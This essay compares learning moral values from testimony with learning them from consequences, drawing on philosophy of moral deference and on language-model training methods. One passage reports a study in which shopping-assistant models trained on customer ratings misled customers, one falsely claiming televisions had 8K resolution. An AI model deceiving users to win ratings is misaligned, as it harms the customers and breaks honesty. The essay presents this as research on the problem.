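# Can values learned purely from testimony match values learned through consequences?

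## What it means to learn a value from telling or from consequences

People learn moral values from what others tell them and from what happens when they act. Testimony here covers the verdicts, reasons and descriptions of experience that a learner accepts from others. Learning from consequences means changing one's dispositions through feedback on one's own actions. A moral disposition is a stable tendency to notice, judge, feel and act in morally relevant ways. Whether testimony alone could produce the same dispositions as consequences is an old question about upbringing and now a practical one about language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. These models are first exposed to morality through text, and developers then shape their conduct with both more text and rewards.

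Suppose Nora has never broken a promise or had to keep one, but has read hundreds of accounts of broken promises, such as a father missing the school play or a neighbour forgetting to fetch medicine. The accounts describe what happened to the people who were counting on those promises. Tom has read nothing of the kind, but he has made promises and broken some, and people have corrected him. A friend stopped speaking to him for a week, and his mother made him apologise. Years later, Nora and Tom each promise to help a friend move house on Saturday, and on Friday night each gets a better invitation. Whether Nora has learned the same value as Tom depends on what she read, what happened to him, and what counts as having the same value.

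### What telling can carry

At a minimum, a book can give Nora the verdict that breaking that promise was wrong. If she believes it only because the author does, she is practising moral deference, and philosophers disagree about how valuable that is. The verdict also covers only that case, so she can't work out from it whether to keep a promise to a man who has since died, or a promise to help with a burglary.

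Reasons cover more cases, but people give different reasons for keeping promises. Many philosophers treat promising as a social practice whose rules people ought to follow because the practice is useful or because fairness requires it (Scanlon, *Promising*, 1998). Others think that a broken promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two more families of theory. In one, a promise binds because people have a special normative power, and in the other, because the parties have made a joint commitment. On all of these theories, the father who missed the play did wrong. They may well differ about the dead man, who has no expectations left to disappoint, so it matters for Nora's later judgments which reasons she read.

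Developers of language models face the same choice between teaching verdicts and teaching reasons. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the character it wants them to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain most of the rules in it because they expect explained values to carry over to new situations better than bare constraints. They also fear that a bare rule can teach the wrong lesson. A model that must recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this does the person no good, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. The document also gives a reason for keeping promises. People sometimes keep one after circumstances have changed because they see lasting value in being someone who keeps their word.

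A description of what something was like need not contain a verdict or an argument. The boy on the stage looks for his father, finds the empty chair and forgets his line. Nora may learn from this description what to look out for, or feel something on the boy's behalf, though no one has told her what to conclude.

Small children already distinguish between being told that something is wrong and having a reason to think so. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* reviews more than 100 studies of preschoolers' moral judgments. Three-year-olds say hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it and no rule forbids it, and they give reasons such as "because it hurts". But they think it is up to the teacher whether they may call her by her first name.

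### What "consequences" can mean

Tom's lessons combine three things that can occur separately. The first is a score, a signal that the learner receives and that makes the behaviour more or less likely, such as a lost privilege, a gold star or, for an AI system, a number. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of such a signal over time. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* discusses this claim. The second is harm to others. Tom's friend is left standing on the pavement with her boxes whether or not he ever hears about it. The third is felt experience, such as Tom's shame, or what he feels when somebody lets him down.

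Someone who burns a hand on a heater learns directly from the pain, but moral cases seldom work like this. *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, a study of mothers' interventions with children aged 14 to 24 months, points out that hitting hurts the victim and does not immediately hurt the child who hits, so the child depends heavily on social signals to learn that it is wrong. Similarly, when Tom breaks a promise, the harm falls on his friend, and Tom has nothing to learn from unless somebody gets angry, scolds him or simply lets him know. So even learning from consequences often requires other people to report or react.

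The three meanings are more clearly distinct for language models. A training score changes the model, but training does not require that anyone be harmed or that the model feel anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a hypothetical "moral" language model with people, whose moral decisions affect their own lives in a way that the model's would not. Askell and colleagues leave open whether models have feelings at all.

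### Four senses of "match"

Nora could match Tom in any of the following senses:

1. The same judgments. Both call the same broken promises wrong.
2. The same actions. On an ordinary Saturday both turn up to carry boxes.
3. The same behaviour in new or tempting situations. Both still turn up when the other invitation is very good and the friend would believe any excuse, or when the promise is of a kind that neither has met before.
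4. The same understanding. Both grasp why breaking the promise would be wrong, well enough to judge cases that nobody has discussed with them.

A learner can have one of these without the next. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 language models and found that nearly all their answers used the language of the most mature stages of moral reasoning, whatever the model's size or the wording of the prompt. Some of the models gave justifications that didn't match the actions they chose. Those models would do well on judgments but poorly on actions.

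Resistance to temptation needs a separate test. In *Promises on the go*, Kanngiesser, Serko and Woike (2023) ran one with students at a German cafeteria, giving each participant €4. Of those who promised to pay back at least half, 63% did so, although they faced no foreseeable penalty for breaking the promise, not even harm to their reputation. In a control group that simply chose whether to return money, 22% returned any. The nearest equivalent for language models is the honeypot test, a staged scenario that gives the model a tempting chance to misbehave.

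The cafeteria result doesn't show why people paid. In the experiments reported in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, participants who kept a promise mostly said they had a duty to keep their word, but the researchers could not rule out that some just disliked disappointing others. Two people can return the same money for different reasons, and the difference would show only if no one expected the money back.

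Understanding is the hardest of the four to measure. Work that *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) builds on separates moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. A test that scores only answers cannot distinguish a competent model from one that merely performs well. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) therefore assess whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them, attaches reasons to them, reaches a coherent judgment and recognises when it needs more information. Models can do much of this. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models listed what a good moral analysis of a case should contain, and their lists included 83 to 89% of the considerations in lists written by people. Naming the considerations is strong evidence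 of one component of understanding, but weaker evidence that the considerations govern what the model does.

A model could apply a value in some contexts and reject it in others, as can happen with factual beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) trained false facts into a language model and measured how deeply it believed them by testing whether it used them in distant contexts, whether it held on to them under challenge, and whether its internal representations of them resembled those of true statements. One model was taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. It used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

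### Where the training methods fall

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. All training methods change the weights, but they differ in what determines the changes.

In pretraining, the training program gives the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities for the next word with the word the author wrote, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of words. The text includes novels, court judgments and advice columns, so it contains many verdicts, reasons and descriptions about broken promises. This is close to Nora's position, except that pretraining rewards predicting the cheat's next sentence as much as predicting his victim's.

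Document training applies the same step to text generated for the purpose. Slocum and colleagues began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the chosen claim was true. A language model proposed types of document that might exist in that world (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), generated ideas for each type, and wrote and revised the documents. The researchers then trained on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. To teach values, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Document training is a form of telling, and the documents can give reasons and descriptions at length.

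Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example responses. The developer pairs each prompt x with a good response y, and training reduces −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y given x. This quantity is zero when the model is certain to give that response and grows as the response becomes less likely. Because the model learns to imitate, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT to behaviour cloning, an older technique for copying an expert.

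Demonstrations fall between telling and consequences. An example response is conduct, so it is closer to Tom's world than a statement about conduct would be. But it is someone else's conduct, and someone has already implicitly judged it good by choosing it as an example. The learner never tries the alternative. Jiang and colleagues make this precise with algebra. Training on a demonstrated response y* changes the weights just as rewarding the model's own responses would, if the reward were 1/π(y* | x) for y* and zero for anything else. (The model produces y* with probability π(y* | x), so on average the two factors cancel.) Imitation is therefore equivalent to learning from a judge who accepts only one answer, chosen before the learner did anything.

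In reinforcement learning (RL), the model answers a prompt x, a function r(x, y) gives its answer y a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is on-policy learning, meaning that the model learns from its own behaviour, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on responses it is given. The often-repeated finding that SFT memorises while RL generalises concerns this difference. How close RL comes to learning from effects on the world depends on where the score comes from. If the model writes a program and is scored on whether the program runs, the score depends on an actual result of what the model wrote.

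RL from human feedback (RLHF) gets its score from people's preferences. After a round of SFT, the model writes several responses to a prompt and human raters choose between them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and RL then trains the first model to score well on those predictions. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call such scores "human prejudgement" because raters judge a response without seeing its consequences. They contrast an expert who judges a cake recipe with a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty. Similarly, if an assistant promises on Monday to deliver a report by Friday, a rater who reads only Monday's exchange scores the promise without knowing whether the assistant will keep it.

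Ratings given before the outcome is known can train a model to serve people badly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small language models as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing the customers and raters. Each customer needed some feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, buying a product without the feature had a utility of −1, and a suitable purchase had a utility equal to the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. When customers rated the conversation as it ended, their satisfaction rose during training while their utility fell below zero. One model claimed 8K resolution for two televisions that lacked it. A rating given at that point reflects what the customer expects, and the assistant shapes that expectation by what it says.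 When raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and utility rose together, and a study with human participants also favoured this method. This is closer to learning from consequences, though the outcome is simulated and the model still learns from a rater's judgement of it.

*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses a scale that runs from explicit rules to values a system learns without any stated principle, and it puts RLHF at the learned end. That is right if the scale measures whether anyone wrote the principle down. On a scale from telling to consequences, RLHF belongs nearer the middle, because the learner acts for itself but the feedback it receives is someone's judgment of what it did.

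### Why no learner is a pure case

Before RLHF, a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human text through pretraining and SFT, and what it learned there continues to influence it during RLHF. The usual objective, as Jiang and colleagues give it, is the expected reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀). The second term measures how far the model π has drifted from the starting model π₀, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Training therefore favors, in part, staying close to what the model learned from text. Kutasov and colleagues also suspect that in situations that safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on expectations about AIs from pretraining.

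Telling can also enter through the reward. When Anthropic published Claude's constitution in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the text to generate documents, conversations, model responses and rankings of possible responses, all of which can be used to train later models. A score based on such a ranking reflects what the constitution's writers wanted. Some RL agents learn without any text. Tennant and colleagues describe some whose rewards are based on moral philosophy, but the designers of those agents put their own moral judgments into the scoring function.

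People learn values from both testimony and consequences from early childhood. *Infant expectations of instant or delayed gratification* describes an experiment in which children under two watched someone receive a marshmallow and the promise of a second one for waiting. The children expected her to wait, and the researchers suggest that this draws on both their own experience and their trust in what others say. Children also experience moral wrongs from several sides. *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* notes that children with conduct problems have been perpetrators, observers and victims. Correction usually comes with words. *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood* distinguishes induction, in which a parent points out what the child's act did to the victim, from discipline that asserts power or withdraws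 love. For example, if Tom's mother tells him "she waited an hour for you", he gets both a consequence and testimony.

Nora did not learn purely from testimony, any more than Tom learned purely from consequences. She can follow the story of the empty chair because she has waited for people herself, and some of them came late. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about learning from experience, noting that a dog learns entirely this way but that human beings are part of what it experiences. Researchers cannot remove the effects of a language model's reading or a person's past experience, but they can give similar learners different further lessons, text for some and feedback for others, and compare what each lesson adds.

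## What moral philosophers say testimony can and cannot pass on

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Alison Hills (2009) argues that adults have strong reasons not to defer to others on moral questions. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently noticed that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend, who says that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor knows the friend is generally reliable and believes her. Writers on both sides of the debate still discuss this example.

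The same kind of trust looks harmless when it concerns an ordinary fact. In *Moral Testimony*, Fletcher (2016) imagines a tourist with tickets to a boxing match. A friend tells him that the stadium is on 21st Street, so he heads there. Then she tells him that watching boxing is morally wrong, and he believes her again and goes back to his hotel. Following her directions seems sensible, but giving up the match only because she says it's wrong seems odd.

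Philosophers who think something really is wrong with Eleanor's way of forming her belief are called pessimists about moral testimony, and their opponents are called optimists. Few pessimists object to every case. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, accepts that children may defer, and perhaps also some adults with good reason to distrust their own judgement. One such adult is Peter, an example from the philosopher Karen Jones. He sincerely opposes sexism but recognises it only when it is blatant, and Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist. The puzzle is about adults who don't have Peter's difficulty. If Eleanor's friend is right and knows what she is talking about, Eleanor apparently gains knowledge, and it is hard to see what could be wrong with that.

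### Is testimony the real source of the unease?

People outside philosophy share the unease. Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, asked 451 people in the United States to read one of two stories. In one, Eleanor believed her friend and became a vegetarian. In the other, she heard the friend's opinion, thought the matter through herself and reached the same conclusion. Readers rated their feelings about Eleanor from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and the average was 2.86 when she deferred and 3.60 when she thought it through. A second experiment, with about 900 people and a seven-point scale, found a similar gap (4.11 against 4.81). When Eleanor only wanted to know how to cook meat, readers gave her 4.94 whether she took the friend's advice or looked into the matter herself. These ratings measure approval, so they don't show that Eleanor learned less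 from her friend than she would have learned by reflecting.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, thinks people misread their unease about relying on others' moral judgement. Her character Sam sees a child drowning, can't decide whether to ruin his new suit, and phones a friend, who tells him to save the child. It is disturbing that Sam needed to ask, but given that he did, phoning was the best thing he could do. Eleanor's mistake is to rely on one friend's view about eating meat, a question on which thoughtful people disagree. Another equally reliable friend might have told her the opposite. An art buyer would make the same mistake by taking one expert's word on whether a painting is a Monet when other experts disagree. Sliwa sees nothing wrong with relying on testimony in more ordinary cases. For example, an engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer parents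 to pay a larger share of the wedding costs. They know that their interests may sway them, so they ask a friend with good judgement and accept the answer.

Fileva (2022) argues in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* that this defence leaves little room for acceptable deference, since anyone who needs to ask an obvious moral question has a defect, and Sliwa herself thinks testimony is unreliable on controversial ones. The wedding example suggests that many questions where deference is acceptable fall between the two. Fileva's stronger point is that someone who could easily work out a restaurant tip needs no excuse for letting a companion do it, but does need one for letting the companion settle a moral question. She therefore defends a moderate pessimism, on which moral deference requires a justification that ordinary deference does not, though people will often have one.

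### Knowledge without understanding

Hills's own explanation rests on moral worth, which an action has when someone does the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and held that only the dutiful one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who means well but gives correct change only because somebody told him that it was right. She argues as follows:

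1. An action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. To act for those reasons, a person must understand why the action is right.
3. Believing a bare verdict on someone's word does not give a person that understanding.
4. So a right action that rests only on a bare verdict lacks moral worth.

By understanding she means a set of six abilities. Let p be the claim that Tom did wrong when he left his friend on the pavement with her boxes, and let q be the reason, that she was counting on him. Let p′ and q′ be a similar claim and a similar reason, such as that a man did wrong to forget his neighbour's medicine because she was relying on him to fetch it. Someone who understands why p can usually do all of the following, and words could teach some of them more easily than others:

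1. Follow someone else's explanation of why p. Listening to explanations is the obvious way to get better at this.
2. Explain why p in their own words. Other people's explanations supply the material, but a learner who has merely memorised one will fail.
3. Conclude that p from the information that q. A teacher can simply state the link: if she was counting on you, you should have gone.
4. Conclude that p′ from the information that q′. A teacher can work through examples but can't list every case in advance.
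5. Give q as the explanation when told that p. A teacher can state this outright too.
6. Give q′ as the explanation when told that p′. No list of examples will cover every case here either.

Nora could therefore get through the case of the boxes with a good memory, but new cases would expose her lack of understanding. Hills compares understanding to know-how, such as swimming, which people acquire by practising and rarely by listening to a description. Fritz points out in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement* that, for Hills, even someone who accepts on trust that q is the reason for p falls short of understanding why p. Her argument therefore applies to reasons as well as verdicts, provided that the learner takes the reasons on trust too.

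Hills's six abilities are all abilities to follow, infer or explain, and Nora could practise every one of them on written cases. She could stop halfway through a story, decide who was in the wrong and why, then compare her answer with the author's. Philip Nickel, another pessimist, has a different list of what understanding requires. It includes acting on the claim when the occasion arises, which nobody can practise on paper. Practice in judging probably goes better with correction, and a teacher who says "no, that isn't why" is giving feedback on something the learner did. Hills's account counts against learning by listening alone, but it doesn't show that a learner has to make promises and break them.

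Sliwa replies that telling can convey reasons as well as verdicts. If someone tells you that what you are about to do is wrong because it is cruel, you can learn both that it is wrong and why. Textbooks and lectures may not be enough for understanding physics, but few people would get far without them. She also denies that relying on testimony gives Sam's act less moral worth. He didn't know what to do, so he couldn't have acted from full understanding, and asking someone better placed to know was itself worthy. Julia Markovits goes further, arguing that a person who acts on moral testimony can act for a good reason, just as a patient does who takes a medicine because a competent doctor recommended it. Hills answers that this blurs a real difference, because the doctor responds to facts about the medicine and the patient responds to the doctor.

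Boyd gives a more detailed reply in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*. In one example, Sascha believes it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures because their lives are worth more than the pleasure of eating them. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister Audrey tells him he shouldn't, because they are really smart. Sascha now understands why he shouldn't eat cuttlefish. In another example, little Sarah knows she mustn't hit her sister because it hurts, but she has never considered her brother's pain. Her mother tells her that hitting him is just as wrong, and Sarah can supply the reason herself. Boyd calls such testimony cooperative because the listener's understanding depends significantly on both the speaker's words and the listener's existing grasp of related reasons.

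Fileva objects that although his sister's testimony helped Sascha understand, he no longer believes on her word once he does. This is mostly a dispute about what to call the result, since both philosophers agree that words can bring a listener to understand. Boyd's condition is more important. Sascha and Sarah could learn so much from a single sentence because each already grasped a closely related reason. Boyd explains how testimony extends moral understanding, but not how Sarah first came to grasp that causing pain is bad.

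In a later article, also called *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) distinguishes two ways of teaching. In transmission, the pupil believes the teacher and gets second-hand knowledge, while propagation leaves the pupil with first-hand knowledge. A pessimist can therefore object to Eleanor's belief and still think that a good teacher could have helped her see for herself what is wrong with eating meat.

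Deferring to others may also hinder moral understanding. Hills thinks that a belief held on someone's word is at best useless, because the believer needs other grounds anyway, and at worst makes her less likely to find them. The philosophy blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony yields only knowledge, but denies that anyone would understand more by ignoring a reliable adviser. Neither side's argument settles whether people stop thinking once they have an answer, which is a question about psychology.

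### Whether a listener may use the knowledge

Robert Hopkins separates two forms of pessimism. On one, moral testimony never makes knowledge available. On the other, which Hopkins thinks stronger, it does, but the listener should not use it:

1. A reliable speaker can make moral knowledge available to a listener.
2. Nobody has the right to a moral belief without grasping the moral grounds for it.
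3. A listener who has heard only a bare verdict does not grasp the grounds.
4. So the listener has no right to the belief, even though it would be knowledge.

Fletcher objects that the rule about grasping the grounds comes too close to restating the unease it should explain. Fileva points out that people constantly break the rule. Most can't say why they think sacrificing one person to save several is permissible in some versions of the trolley problem but not others, and few philosophers tell them to distrust their intuitions because they can't explain them.

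Refusing to defer to other people's moral judgement can be dangerous. David Enoch, an optimist about moral deference, describes himself as easily swayed by emotion when he judges military action, and a colleague as more careful. They have often disagreed at first, and Enoch has later come to share the colleague's view. If he insists on using his own judgement about the next war, he knowingly accepts a higher risk of supporting an unjust one. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, sympathises with pessimism about moral deference but agrees that refusing to defer can be reckless.

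Reisner and Van Weelden (2015), in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, present a starker version of the choice. Their character Gillian is stranded on an island whose inhabitants are at war, where she will face one moral decision after another with no time to think. She can carry an e-reader that scans her beliefs and shows a moral expert's relevant opinion on her glasses, or she can take a pill that speeds up her reasoning, so that she immediately reaches the conclusions she would have reached with more time. The expert is more likely to be right. A strict pessimist must still recommend the pill, even though Gillian will then do wrong more often. The example works less well against moderate pessimists, who can say that deference requires an excuse and that an emergency provides one.

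Hopkins's rule concerns what people may do with a belief. Eleanor might have no right to her belief about meat and still refuse meat for forty years, so the rule is no reason to expect her disposition to be weak.

### Finding someone to trust

Sarah McGrath raises a doubt about moral experts:

1. To defer sensibly, a listener needs evidence that the speaker's moral judgement is unusually reliable.
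2. Getting such evidence requires independent access to the facts, as when people compare a weather forecast with the next day's weather.
3. Nobody has independent access to the moral facts.
4. So clear evidence of moral expertise is hard to find, and deference is seldom well founded.

McGrath also thinks the oddness of moral deference gives us at least some reason to doubt moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. If there are such facts, some people presumably know them better than others, and deferring to those people should seem as normal as deferring to someone about geography.

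Sliwa answers that Eleanor has no independent check on her own judgement either, so the lack of one can't be a reason to rely on herself. People can't check other people's eyesight without using their own, or other people's mathematics without doing some, yet they trust witnesses and mathematicians. A listener needs only some reason to think that this speaker is reliable on this question, and a record like that of Enoch's colleague provides one. McShane, in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony* (*Episteme*, 2019), defends what she calls the No Difference Thesis, which holds that moral testimony justifies belief in the same way, in principle, as any other testimony. She argues that the major theories of testimony support this thesis, both those that require the listener to have separate grounds for trusting the speaker and those that allow trust by default. Lillehammer (2014),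 in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, also denies that moral testimony poses any distinctive puzzle.

The optimists have the stronger argument here. Learning from consequences would not supply the missing check either. When Tom's friend stops speaking to him, he learns that she is angry, but not whether her anger is morally justified.

### Beliefs that don't connect with the rest of a person

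Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as a map app gives directions. A user who is weighing a tasty steak against animal suffering could simply look up the answer. Howell allows that the user may gain knowledge and do the right thing, and locates the trouble in the user's character:

1. A virtuous person's dispositions to judge, feel and act fit together.
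2. Someone who takes a moral verdict on trust may lack the motivation, the intuitions and the related beliefs that would normally go with it.
3. So deference fits badly with virtue, even when the belief is true and the action right.

Howell adds that a person who needs the app may already lack the feelings that would have made the answer obvious. This pessimist argument is the most relevant to whether testimony can produce a moral disposition, because a disposition includes noticing and feeling as well as judging.

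Hills, although a pessimist about moral testimony, doubts that these faults are unique to it. Someone can "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much, or have a gut feeling about stem cell research that is unconnected to their other moral views. A verdict taken on trust can also fit well with what a person already believes, or give them a true belief that they integrate later.

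Knutzen distinguishes between forming a belief on testimony and sustaining it that way. If someone tells you about the mating habits of arctic foxes, you can still cite that person as your only source twenty years later and nobody will mind. But if someone tells you that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong, it is disappointing if you still have no other reason for thinking so after twenty years. Knutzen sees the same ideal in the way adults bring up children. They tell Johnny to stop hitting Suzy, but they also point out that it hurt her and ask how he would feel. Children begin by absorbing rules they can't justify, and their parents hope they will later be able to justify them.

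Howell's argument therefore shows that a belief accepted on trust can remain isolated, not that it must. Whether it does probably depends largely on how much the learner hears. The app delivers a single sentence about a steak. Nora's hundreds of stories about broken promises include motives, excuses, reactions and second thoughts, which give her far more to connect.

### Whether feelings can follow from a verdict

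Fletcher's own explanation of what is odd about deference turns on feelings:

1. People find it hard or impossible to form feelings such as anger, guilt and resentment solely because someone has told them that an act is wrong.
2. A moral judgement either consists partly of such feelings or is a belief that they are fitting.
3. So people who defer will either struggle to make the judgement at all or make it without the feelings that it calls for.

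Suppose a friend says "my cousin did something immoral" and is interrupted before she can say more. The listener can believe her, but has nothing to be angry about. Similarly, people who hear only that someone named Colin is admirable may believe it, but they won't start admiring him. Anger and admiration respond to features that a person or an action appears to have. They also resist instruction, just as diners who find a dish disgusting will go on finding it disgusting after a food critic tells them it is delicious.

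Fletcher finds the same oddness in other areas where judgement and feeling go together. It is strange to declare a painting beautiful because someone else said so, but normal to take their word that the Spanish word *soñoliento* means "sleepy". This is good evidence for his explanation over Hills's, because hers relies on moral worth, which has no bearing on paintings.

Fileva objects that a person can judge a calamity in a distant country to be terrible without feeling distraught, and nobody thinks the judgement improper. This is a fair objection to the view that deference seems wrong because feelings are missing, but it does not challenge the psychological claim that bare verdicts seldom bring feelings with them. Enoch, who defends deference, similarly says that people want one another to respond emotionally to the particular features that make an act wrong, not merely to the news that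 it is wrong.

Description supplies such features. Fletcher limits his argument to testimony that states a moral claim without its grounds, and to listeners who rely on nothing else. He shows how narrow this is with an example Nickel had used to support pessimism. A man's friend, addicted to heroin and alcohol, asks him for a loan to pay the rent, and the man's mother advises him to lend the money only once the friend has got his life together. Fletcher finds nothing wrong with following her advice, because the son can easily guess her reason, which is that the loan might delay a crisis that could help the friend quit. If a guess about the reason can remove the oddness, a full account should do at least as well. The story of the boy who looks for his father and finds an empty chair shows Nora what there is to be angry or sad about. Fletcher thinks a person needs enough acquaintance with a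 thing to produce the feeling, and he doesn't say the acquaintance has to be first-hand. Philosophers who hold that some experiences can't be put into words would set a higher standard.

### What a community needs from its members

Fileva thinks the problem with relying on moral testimony lies in what people owe one another, and that other pessimists are wrong to look for it in the individual believer's understanding, feelings or virtue. By her account, modern Western societies treat the search for moral truth as a joint enterprise and expect every competent adult to contribute arguments and intuitions, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. They discourage people from saying "I believe the war is just because Beth told me that it is" so that everyone gets used to judging for themselves. They don't expect everyone to contribute to physics, because asking everybody's opinion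 wouldn't bring physicists closer to the truth.

Other societies divide the work differently. Religious communities may expect believers to consult a holy book, and traditional ones may defer to their elders. Plato wanted everyone to listen to philosophers. Fileva prefers that people share the work, because an authority may be selfish, and even a wise one will miss things that other people can see.

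Her theory makes the unease about Eleanor much less informative. Eleanor might have excellent values, with full understanding and sympathy on other subjects, and still owe her neighbours her own judgement about meat. People would then disapprove of deference even if it produced the same dispositions as reflection.

### What the pessimists compare deference with

The alternative Hills and Brick have in mind is for Eleanor to think the matter through. She could do that without ever visiting a farm, and she would then have learned no more from consequences than if she had believed her friend. Even if the pessimists are entirely right, it follows only that reflection is better than taking someone's word. Their view doesn't settle whether feedback on a person's own conduct teaches anything that words can't.

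People who learn from consequences can also do the right thing for the wrong reasons. Suppose a shopkeeper used to cheat, lost customers and now gives correct change to keep the rest. He learned honesty from experience, but like Kant's shopkeeper, he is honest out of self-interest. By Hills's standard, his honesty has no more moral worth than that of the man who was only following advice.

First-hand experience does enter the debate, but largely through Sliwa, an optimist. Sliwa regards recognising unfairness as partly a skill, like reading X-rays, which doctors learn by looking at many of them. Someone who grew up with several siblings may be quicker to see when a person is getting less than a fair share, and a student from a minority group may be quicker to recognise a racist remark. Sliwa sees this as a reason for others to defer to them. Testimony lets people benefit from experience they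 haven't had, as long as someone else has had it.

She adds that deferring can build the skill. Her character Anna can't always tell when an email she is writing sounds rude, so she asks a friend, and in time she may learn to notice rudeness herself. Each of the friend's answers is a bare verdict, the kind of testimony that pessimists think least of, but a long run of them might train her judgement in a way that no single one could. The answers are also feedback on Anna's own conduct, like the feedback a language model gets in RLHF, so testimony and consequences are hard to separate in this case.

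Brick reports an experiment in which James Andow found that people were less likely to count a moral belief as knowledge if it came from testimony than if it came from first-hand experience. He found no such difference for descriptive beliefs. People seemed to consider it less legitimate to rely on moral testimony because they expected more disagreement and deception about morality. They may therefore have doubted the speakers more than the possibility of learning morality from words.

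Machines appear in these discussions mainly as advisers. Howell's app and Gillian's e-reader tell people what is right, and Yang, in *Against Moral Deference*, an article in an undergraduate journal, argues that artificial moral agents need not undermine people's practical wisdom. A language model that learns values from text is instead a learner, like Eleanor, and some of the arguments apply to it better than others. Researchers can test it for Hills's six abilities by giving it new cases and asking for reasons. Fletcher's argument assumes a learner that can feel. If a model has no feelings, neither a verdict in its training text nor a reward can give it any.

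## Arguments that experience and practice add something words lack

The debate over moral deference compares believing someone with thinking for oneself, and Nora can do both without ever making a promise. Some philosophers think she would still be missing something, but they disagree about whether it is a trained character, an acquaintance with how things feel, or evidence about which values are worth having.

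### Practice

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that intellectual virtue comes mainly from teaching and moral virtue from habit. People have sight before they use it, but he thinks they acquire justice and courage through practice, as they learn the lyre by playing it. "We become just by doing just acts," he writes. He compares people who theorise about virtue instead of practising it to patients who listen attentively to their doctor but follow none of his instructions.

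This sounds circular, since anyone who does just acts seems to be just already. Aristotle replies that a person can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because someone told him what to write, without being a grammarian. Similarly, a person who does a just act is just only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchangeable character. Aristotle gives knowledge little weight and thinks the other two conditions come from doing just acts often. Nora's reading might then give her only knowledge, the least important of the three.

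Tom probably kept his first promise because his mother told him to, so his practice began with testimony. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, takes this to be Aristotle's view of upbringing in general. He distinguishes "the that", which is knowing that an act is just, from "the because", which is understanding why. Children need adults to tell them which acts are just and to guide their conduct, so that by doing those acts they discover that what they heard was true. When a child taught this way says he has learned that sharing is just, he can mean more by it than a child who only heard it and believed it.

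On Burnyeat's reading of Aristotle, practice adds pleasure in acting well. Aristotle judges character by what people enjoy. He calls people temperate if they gladly pass up a bodily pleasure, and self-indulgent if they pass it up but resent doing so. By this standard, if Tom carries his friend's boxes while sulking about the party, he still has to learn to enjoy keeping his word because it is the right thing to do, which Burnyeat thinks takes time.

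It is hard to see how this could get started. If Tom enjoys keeping a promise because it is just, he already values justice. If he doesn't value it yet, missing the party is unpleasant, and missing ten parties may be no better. Aristotle concedes that brave acts are often painful even for the brave. A rival reading therefore gives the main role to pain. On this reading, people first behave well because they fear punishment, then because they feel ashamed when someone shows them that they acted badly, and eventually because they want to avoid regret. This fits Tom better, since what he remembers is his friend's week of silence.

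Silence and scolding are both feedback, so perhaps Tom learns from the feedback, and his actions only give others something to respond to. Aristotle's example of the lyre supports this. He says that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, which is why people need teachers. A boy who breaks his promises and hears no complaint is practising too. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, apply Aristotle to machine learning and list three ways to shape what a machine finds rewarding: other people's reactions to its conduct, its own reflection on what it did, and observation of moral exemplars, which a learner can do without having acted itself.

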